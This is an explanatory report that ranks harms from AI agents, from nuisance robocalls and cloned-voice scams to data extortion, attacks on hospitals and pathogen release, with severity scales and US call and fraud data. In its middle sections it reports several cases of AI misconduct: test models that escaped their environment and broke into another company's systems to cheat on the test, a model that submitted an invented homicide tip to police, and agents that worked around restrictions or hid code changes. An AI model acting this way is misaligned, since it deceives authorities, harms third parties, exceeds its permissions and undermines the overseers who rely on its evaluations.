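# Ranking the harms of AI agents, from nuisance calls and scams to cyber attacks and misuse of biological laboratories

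## What a harm ladder is, and what agents add to older kinds of misuse

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a phone line, a web browser, a computer terminal or laboratory software. The abilities that make agents useful to a business also make them useful to a fraudster, an extortionist or someone who wants to spread a disease. The harms range from a phone call that wastes ten seconds to an epidemic. Those who guard against them, such as regulators, bank fraud teams and safety teams at AI companies, have limited staff and money, so they have to decide which harms to work on first.

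A harm ladder, which orders possible harms from least to most serious, helps with part of that decision. The same problem arises outside AI, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, points to two general guides. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes that organisations have to set priorities because resources are limited and some risks are more severe than others. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk of any kind, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then spending effort in proportion. A harm ladder covers only impact, and it is easy to forget that likelihood is also needed to rank the risks.

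### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot can write a telephone script, but a person must still find the numbers, dial and do the talking. An agent with a phone line can dial, hold the conversation, note the result and ring the next number. The two may use the same model and differ only in their scaffolding, the tools and code that connect a model to the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines an agent as a system that can adapt, use tools and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

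That last condition matters most for misuse, because it removes the person who used to be involved in every step. A model is also often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The supporting studies date largely from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap in current models is uncertain. The finding is still a reason not to treat a chatbot's refusals as proof of how an agent will behave.

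### The vocabulary of risk

*Misuse* is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. A fraudster who has a calling agent phone a list of pensioners is misusing it, whereas a clinic's appointment agent that rings a patient at three in the morning is malfunctioning. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses a similar test. Under its rules, coders look at the use that led to the harm and ignore whether the system worked, so a case can count as misuse even if the system ran exactly as designed.

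Some incidents look like misuse but are not. Carter Musheno describes one in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody had asked the models to break in, so the incident counts as an AI error, even though Hugging Face experienced it as an attack.

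A *threat model* is a written account of who could cause a harm, with what means, against whom, by which steps and with what result. It must be more specific than "criminals might use AI". One might begin with a small gang that uses a cloned voice to ring grandparents and ask for bail money. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (hosted at artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls this "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

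*Severity* is how bad a harm is if it happens, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. A scam that empties a $20,000 savings account has a severity of $20,000. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, defines severity in nearly the same way but gives it a separate value for each group that could suffer the harm. This is sensible because losing $20,000 matters more to a pensioner than to a bank. *Likelihood* is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period, say a one-in-fifty chance that a given household loses money to a phone scam this year.

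*Expected harm* is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its likelihood, summed over all the outcomes. Suppose a company faces, in one year, a 10% chance of an intrusion that costs $1 million and a 0.1% chance of one that costs $500 million. Its expected harm is $100,000 plus $500,000, or $600,000. Five sixths of that sum comes from an event the company will probably never see. This is *tail risk*, the part of a risk that comes from rare, very large losses, and it usually doesn't show up in a record of ordinary years.

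*Uplift* is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the tools available without it. If a novice completes two steps of a ten-step laboratory task with a search engine and five with an AI model, the uplift is three steps. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes misuse that it disrupted. It uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm an actor causes with AI, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Both definitions compare what an actor does with AI to what they could do without it, so a model that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

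### Five rungs, and four ways that harm grows

The ladder has five rungs, each a threat model:

- A: an agent places unwanted calls in bulk, with an artificial voice, to anyone who picks up.
- B: a scammer clones the voice of someone's relative and asks for money by phone.
- C: intruders copy an organisation's data and demand payment for keeping it private.
- D: a cyber attack stops an essential service, such as a hospital or a power supply.
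- E: someone deliberately releases a dangerous pathogen, a microorganism that causes disease.

Harm grows from A to E in four ways, three of them familiar from outside AI. *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a definition in the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework for companies that report on human rights, bases severity on how grave an impact is, how many people it affects, and how easily those people could return to their earlier position. The fourth way is spread beyond the first target. The EU Code lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk.

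The simplest way to rank harms is by loss per victim. An unwanted call wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time and causes some irritation, a cloned-voice scam can take a family's savings, and a hospital outage or an epidemic can kill people.

The number of victims per act is easier to get wrong, because a campaign of calls may reach millions of people even though each call reaches only one. One successful attack on a power supply, by contrast, affects everybody who depends on it. The EU Code also has a term for this, "asymmetric impact", which means that a few actors or events cause disproportionate damage.

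The chance of reversing a harm also falls as severity rises. The nuisance of a call ends when the recipient hangs up, and a bank can sometimes recover a transfer. But nobody can take back what a criminal has learned from copied data, and death is permanent. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) argues on ethical grounds that reversibility should be considered separately, because an irreversible harm rules out repair and compensation. The paper reaches this conclusion from several moral theories, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and theories of justice, so it depends less on any one of them.

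Harms on the upper rungs differ from those lower down mainly in how far they spread. A nuisance call affects only the person who answers it. Data theft can reach further. Anthropic tracked intruders who breached one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Essential services depend on one another, so stopping one can disrupt others. Bengio and colleagues cite New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, where the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. A contagious pathogen spreads from victim to victim without any further action by the attacker.

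These four do not all increase together from one rung to the next. C is arguably harder to reverse than D, because power can be restored after an outage but stolen medical records can't be made private again. The rungs also overlap, and a one-day outage at a small clinic may well do less harm than the theft of a whole country's identity records. The order from A to E is a judgement about serious but credible cases of each, so a particular case can be more or less harmful than its rung suggests.

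### What agents change

Automated nuisance calls, impostors, extortion, sabotage and biological weapons are older than language models. Agents lower the cost of labour and the skill an attacker needs, and they raise the number of attempts an attacker can make. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of research on agents in cyber attacks, treats the combined effect as a kind of inflation in threats, in which operations that once took months of work and expert help shrink to hours.

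Labour used to protect most people from a careful fraud. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, takes the example of spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a deceptive message to one person. Someone has to spend hours or days studying the victim, and most victims do not pay, so the work makes sense only against high-value targets. Everyone else gets the crude mass mailing. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the economics into a formula:

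value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing it

Take two computer programs, one with ten million users and one with ten thousand. An attack on the smaller one is cheaper to prepare, but not a thousand times cheaper. Say the attacker makes $1 per user, and preparation costs $1 million for the large program and $50,000 for the small one. The first attack earns $9 million and the second loses $40,000. If an agent cuts the second preparation cost to $500, the small program yields a profit of $9,500 and its users lose the protection that obscurity gave them. (The user numbers come from the paper; the dollar figures are only for illustration.)

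The same change affects what criminals can do with each victim. They used to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a tailored attack on a few. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for secrets, at a cost of roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest services. A person spending one minute on each email would need more than 8,000 hours. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype for extortion that replaced a team of operators with a language model and used about $0.70 of computation per complete run. Gangs at the time favoured large victims and collected more than $2 million per payout on average. At $0.70 an attempt, small firms become worth attacking too, although that figure covers only computation, and a real gang still has to collect the money and avoid arrest.

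Cheap labour leads to more attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one success per thousand, the chance is 2% after twenty attempts and 63% after a thousand. A model's unreliability matters less in attacks than in honest work. A hospital could hardly use a system that invents facts one time in ten, but Carlini and colleagues observe that if one attack in ten fails because the model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. The formula overstates the attacker's chances, though, because real attempts are not independent. A phone company or a bank that spots the first hundred may be able to block the rest.

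The clearest evidence that agents reduce the skill an attacker needs comes from Anthropic, which writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals. In its cases, a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The humans still picked the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Agents can also supply skills outside computing. In one case, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to run a covert recruitment effort in Syrian dialect, which suggests that a language barrier may now do little to protect people from phone scams. Anthropic selected these cases as its most notable and sees only its own products, so they show what some attackers can do but are weak evidence of how many do it.

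How much AI adds depends heavily on who is using it, and for what. A novice with no laboratory gains advice but still lacks materials, equipment and practice. According to CSIS, the main difference between the two fields is that a cyber operation happens entirely on computers, where an agent can carry out most of the steps, while biology has physical chokepoints. A trained person in a well-equipped laboratory may therefore gain more from the same model than the novice does. Cheap labour and endless repetition add most to A and B, while all three changes affect C and D. For E the main question is skill, at least while experiments need human hands. Some automated laboratories already work without them.

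### Severity is not priority

The ladder ranks harms only by severity, unlike two similar orderings. CSIS also describes a ladder, but its rungs are an actor's resources, such as money, expertise and materials. They lead up to a gate, the point at which a harm becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. Carlini places phishing and bioweapons on one spectrum, ordered roughly by how capable a model would have to be. Harms that are harder to cause are often more severe, but a cheap, easy attack on a badly defended hospital can kill people, while an ingenious attack on a well-defended company may only disrupt its work for an afternoon.

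Deciding which harms to address first takes more than a severity ranking. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists the factors the company weighs: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution, and the feasibility of mitigation. A severity ladder leaves out likelihood, the technology's contribution, and feasibility, any of which can change the order of priorities. A team that can block most nuisance calls with a cheap filter, but can do almost nothing about pathogens, may be right to start with the calls.

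Likelihood alone can change which of two harms ranks higher. Suppose unwanted AI calls are certain to cost ten million people $2 each in wasted time over a year, a total of $20 million, and the release of a pathogen would do $100 billion of damage, the level above which Saeri and colleagues class a financial loss as catastrophic. If the chance of a release in that year is 1 in 10,000, its expected harm is $10 million, half that of the calls. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, its expected harm is $100 million, five times that of the calls. Few people would claim to know the chance to within a factor of ten.

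## Writing down a threat model and choosing a scale of severity

Anyone estimating how likely a harm is has to first define the harm exactly and say how they will measure it. Both choices can change a threat's rank before anyone collects evidence.

### Seven fields

A threat model is usually specific enough for two readers to picture the same event if it states the actor, intent, access, target, chain of steps, result and existing defences. Only some of these involve AI. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines for AI developers, misuse risk also depends on the attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences. Harming the public often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them.

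For B, the cloned-voice scam, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Question | Entry for B |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who does it, and with what skill and money? | A gang of four with no technical training |
| Intent | What do they want? | Quick money |
| Access | Which AI systems and other means do they have? | A voice-cloning service, an agent with a phone line, a recording of the relative |
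| Target | Who suffers? | Grandparents with savings |
| Chain of steps | What has to go right, in order? | Choose a family, clone the voice, call, persuade the listener, collect the money, move it beyond the bank's reach |
| Result | How bad is it, in a stated unit? | $20,000 lost per successful call, and a lasting fear of the phone |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the way? | Call blocking, bank checks on unusual transfers, a listener who hangs up and rings the grandchild |

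AI can help with the first four steps in the chain, but the last two still need bank accounts and people willing to use them. A gang that makes a hundred times as many calls will therefore not necessarily collect a hundred times as much money, which is hard to see until someone writes the steps out.

The template also works for harm that nobody intends. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the street where a killing took place. The site contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police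 a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The actor here was the model, running in Anthropic's own test. No person intended to deceive the police. The model had access to the live internet, and its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Nobody chose the target, though detectives and a victim's family could have been harmed. The chain ran from a random page to an invented task, a false statement and a submitted form. The tip would then have reached a detective, but it was marked as spam and the police never received it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), they learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

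Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) counts this among several cases with "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of what happened, but a threat model also has to cover the harm the same chain of events could cause if the spam marking failed, such as wasting detectives' time or throwing suspicion on someone who lives on that street.

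The empty intent field affects the choice of defence, because banning abusive customers would not have helped here. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation does not fit the false tip well, since no instruction forbade using the form, and clearer instructions might have prevented it. The AI Safety Institute's draft excludes accidental harms, so a team that relied on it alone would have nowhere to record the case.

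### Why "AI helps hackers" has no rank

The statement "AI helps hackers" fills in none of the seven fields. It could describe a teenager who defaces a school website, a gang that extorts a dentist or a state that cuts off a city's electricity. It also doesn't specify the kind of help. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) puts the greater risk in the help attackers get across all the stages of an operation, whereas many commentators worry about AI producing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Defenders worried about exploits would hurry to fix flaws, but if they were also worried about the later stages, they would look for intruders already inside the network.

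A specific threat model describes an event, such as "a gang uses an agent to copy 500,000 patient records from a hospital group and demands $2 million for keeping them private". People can disagree about how bad that is, but they will be judging the same event. Anthropic similarly argues that once researchers can point to an agent that altered records or hid a code change against its user's instructions, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

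Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, a paper at the AIES conference on AI and ethics, build this requirement into a method for judging how likely a misuse is. Before the assessment starts, the assessor names a system X and a malicious use Y. X is usually obvious, because it is the product someone is about to release. The possible Ys are almost endless, and the paper suggests finding them by asking experts, studying past incidents, reading existing lists of risks, following what worries policymakers and modelling threats. The assessor then works through three stages, which give the framework its name:

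- *Plausibility*: can X do Y at all, even once? Testers usually find out by playing the attacker. They do not need definitive proof, and success at a closely related task may be enough.
- *Performance*: how well does X do Y? Researchers measure quality, reliability and cost, and compare the results with other methods, including a person doing the same work.
- *Observed use*: do people actually use X for Y? The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, journalists' investigations and databases of incidents.

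Each kind of evidence has a weakness. If testers fail to get a dangerous result, the model may be incapable of it, or they may have used the wrong prompt or given it too few tools. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest leaving a safety margin by counting a model that comes close as capable. Records of observed use miss the criminals who hide best. For B, the stages run from a cloned voice that fools one relative in a test, to a success rate measured against a human impostor's, to police reports of real victims. A successful demonstration is weak evidence of how many grandparents lose money. Nobody wants to wait for observed use of a pathogen, so assessors of that threat have to rely on the two weaker kinds of evidence.

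Regrouping threats can change their ranking, even when each is well described. Suppose phone scams cost a country $300 million a year and data theft costs $200 million, so scams rank first. Splitting the scams into calls that impersonate relatives, banks and the government, at $100 million each, would put data theft first without changing the losses.

If each threat is instead rated by its worst possible outcome, merging threats raises the milder ones to the level of the worst. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, treats cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm as a single risk. The experts placed it among the five most severe of 24, but we can't tell whether cyberattacks would have made the top five without weapon development. Threats D and E fall under this risk, while B falls under "fraud, scams, and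 targeted manipulation". C spans three risks, because the break-in is a cyberattack, the demand for payment is blackmail (which the survey lists under fraud), and the stolen data is a loss of privacy.

A sensible rule is to split a threat when its parts involve different actors or need different defences, and otherwise leave it whole. Ranking the list again under another reasonable grouping helps show whether the order depends partly on how the threats were grouped.

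### Five levels and ten areas of harm

Once the threats are on paper, they need a common scale. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, publishes the one that the experts in the survey used when they estimated how likely each level of harm was. In condensed form:

| Area | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | At most minor injuries | Serious injuries, no deaths | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
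| Infrastructure | Brief local disruption | Significant local disruption | Regional disruption, or failure of a critical service | Regional to national collapse | Continental to global collapse |
| Property damage | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1M | $1M–$100M | $100M–$10B | $100B or more |
| Financial loss | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1M | $1M–$100M | $100M–$10B | $100B or more |
| Environment | Minor, reversible | Partly or mostly reversible | Major and long-term | Ecosystem collapse, irreversible habitat damage | Continental devastation or worse |
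| Toxic or malicious content | Moderately offensive | Highly offensive, or misinformation that harms thousands | Harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust |
| Differential treatment | Noticeable bias | Clear discrimination | Institutionalised discrimination | Systemic oppression | Systemic oppression worldwide |
| Human and civil rights | Limited restrictions | Serious restrictions on thousands | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Complete abolition of rights |
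| Democratic norms | Minor violations | Election interference | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse |
| Privacy | Contained breach of basic data | Up to 1,000 people identifiable | Up to 1 million people | Over 1 million people | Total surveillance state |

When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level among them. This rule is simple, and it prevents milder harms from lowering the rating of a risk that could cause a death. But a risk that reaches level 3 for six types of harm gets the same rating as one that reaches it for only one.

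The money levels are logarithmic, which means that each step up multiplies the loss by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Between $10,000 and $10 billion the factor is 100, and a formula gives the level of a loss of *L* dollars:

level = log₁₀(*L*) ÷ 2, rounded down

A loss of $20,000 has a base-10 logarithm of about 4.3, so it falls on level 2, as does a loss of $900,000. Such wide levels suit a field where estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. A scale with equal steps of $1 billion would put nearly every scam and data theft in the lowest level. However, there is a gap at the top of the scale, where losses between $10 billion and $100 billion belong to no level. The levels for physical harm are less even. Level 4 runs from a hundred casualties to a million, so an outage that kills 150 people shares a level with an epidemic that kills 900,000.

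Averaging logarithmic levels can also be misleading. A threat that is certain to cost $10 million is at level 3. A threat with an even chance of costing $1,000 (level 1) or $100 billion (level 5) also averages level 3, but its expected loss is about $50 billion, 5,000 times as much. Anyone calculating expected harm has to convert levels back to dollars or deaths before multiplying by a probability.

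### A million deaths and $100 billion

The catastrophic level begins at more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, which implies that the two are about equally bad. We can check this by converting deaths into dollars with the value of a statistical life, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts at $14.2 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, not the value of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, then preventing one expected death is worth $14.2 million to the group.

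At that rate, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, or 142 times the financial threshold for the same level, and $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. The scale therefore ranks some harms oddly. A financial loss of $100 billion is catastrophic, while an epidemic that kills 900,000 people is only severe, even though the Department's rate values those deaths at $12.8 trillion. The two thresholds would match only if a life were valued at $100,000.

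The two columns agree better at lower levels. One death, valued at $14.2 million, is level 3 in both. But eight deaths are worth more than $100 million, which is level 4 in the money column, while up to 99 deaths are still level 3 in the physical column.

In the scale's defence, experts filling in a survey need recognisable reference points more than an exact conversion between deaths and dollars, and a $100 billion disaster would probably kill people too. The value of a statistical life also has weaknesses. It is derived from small risks to many people and may not hold for a million deaths at once, which could damage a society far beyond the sum of the individual losses. It depends on income, so calculating it separately for each country would give less weight to deaths in poor countries. It also changes over time, and the Department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. Still, even at a quarter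 of the current figure, a million deaths would be worth 35 times the financial threshold.

The safest course is to record deaths and dollars separately, convert them at a stated rate only when a decision requires it, and check whether the ranking changes when the rate is halved or doubled. Injuries can be converted the same way, because the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also provides comparable values for preventing them.

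### Privacy, fear, trust and reversibility

The MIT scale doesn't measure several areas of harm in dollars. Its privacy levels are mostly based on the number of people whose data leaked, and its levels for rights and democratic norms rely largely on description. This avoids inventing a dollar value for a free election, but it leaves open how a level 4 privacy harm compares with a level 4 financial harm. Counting people also treats a leaked email address the same as a leaked psychiatric record, as long as both identify someone.

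The scale has no column for fear, and it includes trust only when trust breaks down across a society. These gaps matter most at the lower levels. A grandmother who has heard what sounded like her grandson crying for help may stop answering the phone, and then miss a call from her doctor. The Philadelphia tip would score level 1 in every column, yet a tip line is useful only while detectives can believe some of the tips. Analysts could ask people what they would pay to avoid such harms, as they do for risks of death, but the answers would probably depend heavily on how the question was worded. Describing these harms in a note next to the level is cruder but often more honest.

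The scale considers reversibility only in its environmental column. For the other areas, an analyst can label each placement as recoverable within weeks, recoverable within years, or permanent. The label is best used to rank threats on the same level. Using it to raise a threat's level would count some harms twice, because the physical column already reflects the permanence of death.

### Where the five threats fall

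Each placement below is for the single case named beside it.

| Threat | Case | Level | Reversible? | What would change the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unwanted calls | 10 million people waste time on a call | 1 | Within weeks | A price on their time: $2 each makes $20M, level 3 |
| B: cloned-voice scam | One family loses $20,000 | 2 | Sometimes | Counting the whole campaign: 1,000 families make $20M, level 3 |
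| C: data theft and extortion | Intruders copy the records of 500,000 people | 3 | Permanent | Records of over 1 million people: level 4 |
| D: attack on an essential service | A hospital group shuts down for days and some patients die | 3 | Service yes, deaths no | A national power collapse, or 100 deaths: level 4 |
| E: release of a pathogen | A contagious disease spreads between countries and kills over 1 million | 5 | Permanent | Fewer deaths: level 4, or level 3 if under 100 |

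The placement of A depends on what counts as a loss. The scale covers only *direct* financial loss, and people who hang up on an automated call lose no money. Counting the value of their time would move the campaign up two levels. The placement of B depends on whether the unit is one family, as a bank's fraud team would see it, or the whole campaign, as a regulator would. Either is reasonable as long as the same unit applies to every threat on the list. If one scam were compared with a year of data thefts, the choice of units would determine the ranking.

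E ranks highest because its worst case is the largest, though a pathogen that does not spread from person to person might kill fewer people than a long power cut.

The most awkward placements are C and D, which tie. A larger theft, of two million people's records, would even rank higher (level 4) than a hospital shutdown that kills 50 patients (level 3). To test that order, we can convert the deaths to money at $14.2 million each. The 50 deaths come to $710 million, so the theft would have to do $355 of harm to each person to be equally bad. That is believable for psychiatric records but not for a list of email addresses.

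## Automated calls and scams: counting the harm

Estimates such as $2 for the time a nuisance call wastes, or $20,000 for a family's loss to a voice-cloning scam, are assumptions until someone checks them against data. The United States collects a lot of data on unwanted calls and fraud, but very little of it separates cases that involve AI from those that involve only older technology.

### Fifty billion calls, and why two trends disagree

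Most US figures for robocalls come from YouMail, a call-blocking company that estimates national totals from calls to its own users. Digital IT News' *YouMail Reports Robocall Volume Spikes in December* puts the 2025 total at 52.5 billion robocalls, slightly fewer than in 2024 and within the five-year range of 50 to 55 billion. But Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025), in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, found in YouMail's data that scam and telemarketing calls had reached a six-year high.

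Both are right, because YouMail's total includes automated calls that people want, such as a pharmacy's reminder or a notice that a school has closed. Those calls became rarer in 2025 while the unwanted ones multiplied:

| Type of call | 2024 (billions) | 2025 (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketing and scams | 25.7 | 29.6 | +3.9 |
| Notifications | 15.4 | 13.3 | −2.1 |
| Payment reminders | 11.7 | 9.4 | −2.3 |
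| All robocalls | 52.8 | 52.5 | −0.3 |

(The 2024 figures for each type follow from YouMail's percentage changes, and rounding explains why the 2025 column doesn't quite add up.)

The six-year high in unwanted calls may not hold for the whole of 2025. Murray and colleagues had data only to September, and the average for those nine months, 2.56 billion calls a month, had only "edged past" the 2019 level. The full-year average works out lower, at about 2.47 billion a month.

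People who repeat these numbers often misstate what they cover. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* counts only unwanted robocalls, although the total was nearer 4.4 billion a month. A statement from New Hampshire's attorney general, which the City of Rochester (2026) posted, refers to 29.6 billion "scam robocalls and texts". But YouMail gives the same number for telemarketing and scam calls together, and much telemarketing is irritating but not fraudulent.

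More recent data do not show a large increase in calls. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), there were 2.13 billion unwanted calls in July 2026, below the 2025 average. Robocalls of all types totaled 48.7 billion over the preceding twelve months, the lowest twelve-month total since September 2022. Cheap AI callers could still be replacing older recordings, but they haven't visibly raised the total.

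The true volume may differ from YouMail's estimate by a factor of two. Murray and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 31% of American adults reported at least one scam call a day, including 21% who reported several. If "several" means at least two, the average is more than 15 scam calls per adult per month. YouMail's figures imply about nine, even with telemarketing included. Some of the gap may come from human scammers, whose calls a count of robocalls would miss, and some may come from respondents' faulty memory.

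### A trap for robocallers

Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), researchers at the communications company Infobip, measured the calls more directly in *Robocalls*. They set up a honeypot of more than 100,000 phone numbers that exist only to attract unwanted calls. They monitored it between June 2025 and February 2026, with two breaks, and published 8.7 million call records. Only about a tenth of the numbers were American, but these received 95% of the calls. US numbers received an average of roughly 700 calls each over the period, compared with four for numbers elsewhere.

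Seven hundred calls is nearly three a day. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) puts the national average at about 13 robocalls per person per month, so the honeypot's numbers clearly attract more calls than an ordinary phone. The honeypot data is therefore poor evidence of total call volume, but better evidence of how robocallers behave.

For most of the period the honeypot rejected calls and logged them. At other times it answered, warned the caller that it was recording, and recorded any call that continued. Most of these recordings lasted less than 20 seconds, and only about a quarter of the US ones contained any speech. A silent call may be a check that a number works, or the dialling software may be waiting to hear a person before it plays its message. The number of calls dropped, sometimes tenfold, when the honeypot began answering, which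 suggests many robocallers can tell when they have reached a machine.

The honeypot data don't show how many calls used AI, because Altwlkany and colleagues counted prerecorded and artificial voices together. YouMail's categories don't separate them either. The volume of unwanted robocalls is therefore a rough upper limit for threat A, bulk calls by AI agents, and the actual number of those calls could be far lower.

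### The rule on artificial voices

In the US, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits non-emergency calls to mobile phones in a prerecorded or artificial voice unless the recipient has consented beforehand. The consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A clinic's AI agent may therefore call a patient who has agreed to such calls, but an agent that calls strangers to sell them insurance breaks the law, even if everything it says about the product is true.

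Enforcement is much harder. Phone companies now attach a digital signature to many calls to show whether the caller ID is genuine, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the system examines only routing data and cannot detect whether an AI will be speaking. An agent with a properly registered number would pass the check. The FCC can impose fines but has to ask the Justice Department to collect them in court. The department actively pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023.

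Action against the phone companies that carry the calls has had clearer results. Lingo Telecom agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million after transmitting robocalls with a cloned voice and a false caller ID. A year later the FCC cut almost 1,400 companies off from the US network for not complying with its rules. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

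Robocalls fell to a multi-year low in October 2025, two months after the mass disconnection. The timing suggests that the disconnection helped, but monthly volume had risen by more than 15% by July 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes this as the usual pattern, in which robocallers find new numbers or other ways around each measure.

### What ten seconds cost

Pricing the nuisance takes one multiplication and two assumptions:

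cost = number of calls × (seconds lost per call ÷ 3,600) × value of an hour

Suppose that an unwanted call takes ten seconds of someone's time on average and that an hour of that time is worth $20. Ten seconds is a guess at the average across calls that a filter stops before the phone rings, calls that people glance at and decline, and the few that people listen to. On these assumptions, each call costs 5.6 cents, and the 29.6 billion unwanted calls of 2025 took about 82 million hours, worth $1.6 billion, or just under $5 per US resident.

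At three seconds per call, the total falls to about $500 million. At 20 seconds, longer than most of the honeypot's recordings, it rises to $3.3 billion. All three totals are within level 4 on the MIT scale ($100 million to $10 billion).

This is the annual cost of all unwanted robocalls in the country, which is too large a unit for threat A. ConsumerAffairs mentions one campaign offering "pre-approved" personal loans that placed more than 40 million calls in July 2026. At 5.6 cents each, those calls cost about $2.2 million, which is level 3. If AI agents placed 5% of all unwanted calls, their share of the annual cost would be about $80 million, also level 3.

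Adding up seconds in this way may overstate the harm. Nobody can do much with a spare ten seconds, so 360 people who lose ten seconds each have arguably lost less than one person who loses an hour. But the calculation also leaves out what people lose by avoiding the calls. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) recommends not answering unknown callers, which means missing some wanted calls.

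### What the FBI counted

Scams leave better records than nuisance calls, because some victims report them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related fraud in its 2025 figures, recording 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million. That was about 4% of the record $20.9 billion in losses from all crimes reported to the centre.

The $893 million measures reported fraud with an apparent connection to AI, not how much fraud AI added. The centre works from complaints, so the "AI-related" label depends on someone having recognised or suspected that AI was involved. A grandmother who still believes she spoke to her grandson's lawyer will not mention a synthetic voice, while someone else may blame AI for a call from a skilled human impostor. Even where AI was used, the same criminal might have succeeded without it.

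Some victims don't report their losses, so the true total is higher than the $893 million in the FBI's records. How much higher depends on the size of the unreported losses. If only one dollar in ten is reported, the total is $8.9 billion. But people probably report large losses more often than small ones. If nine victims go unrecorded for every one who complains, and each loses $2,000, compared with an average of about $40,000 in the recorded complaints, the unreported cases add only about $400 million, for a total of $1.3 billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of seven, but both keep the harm at level 4.

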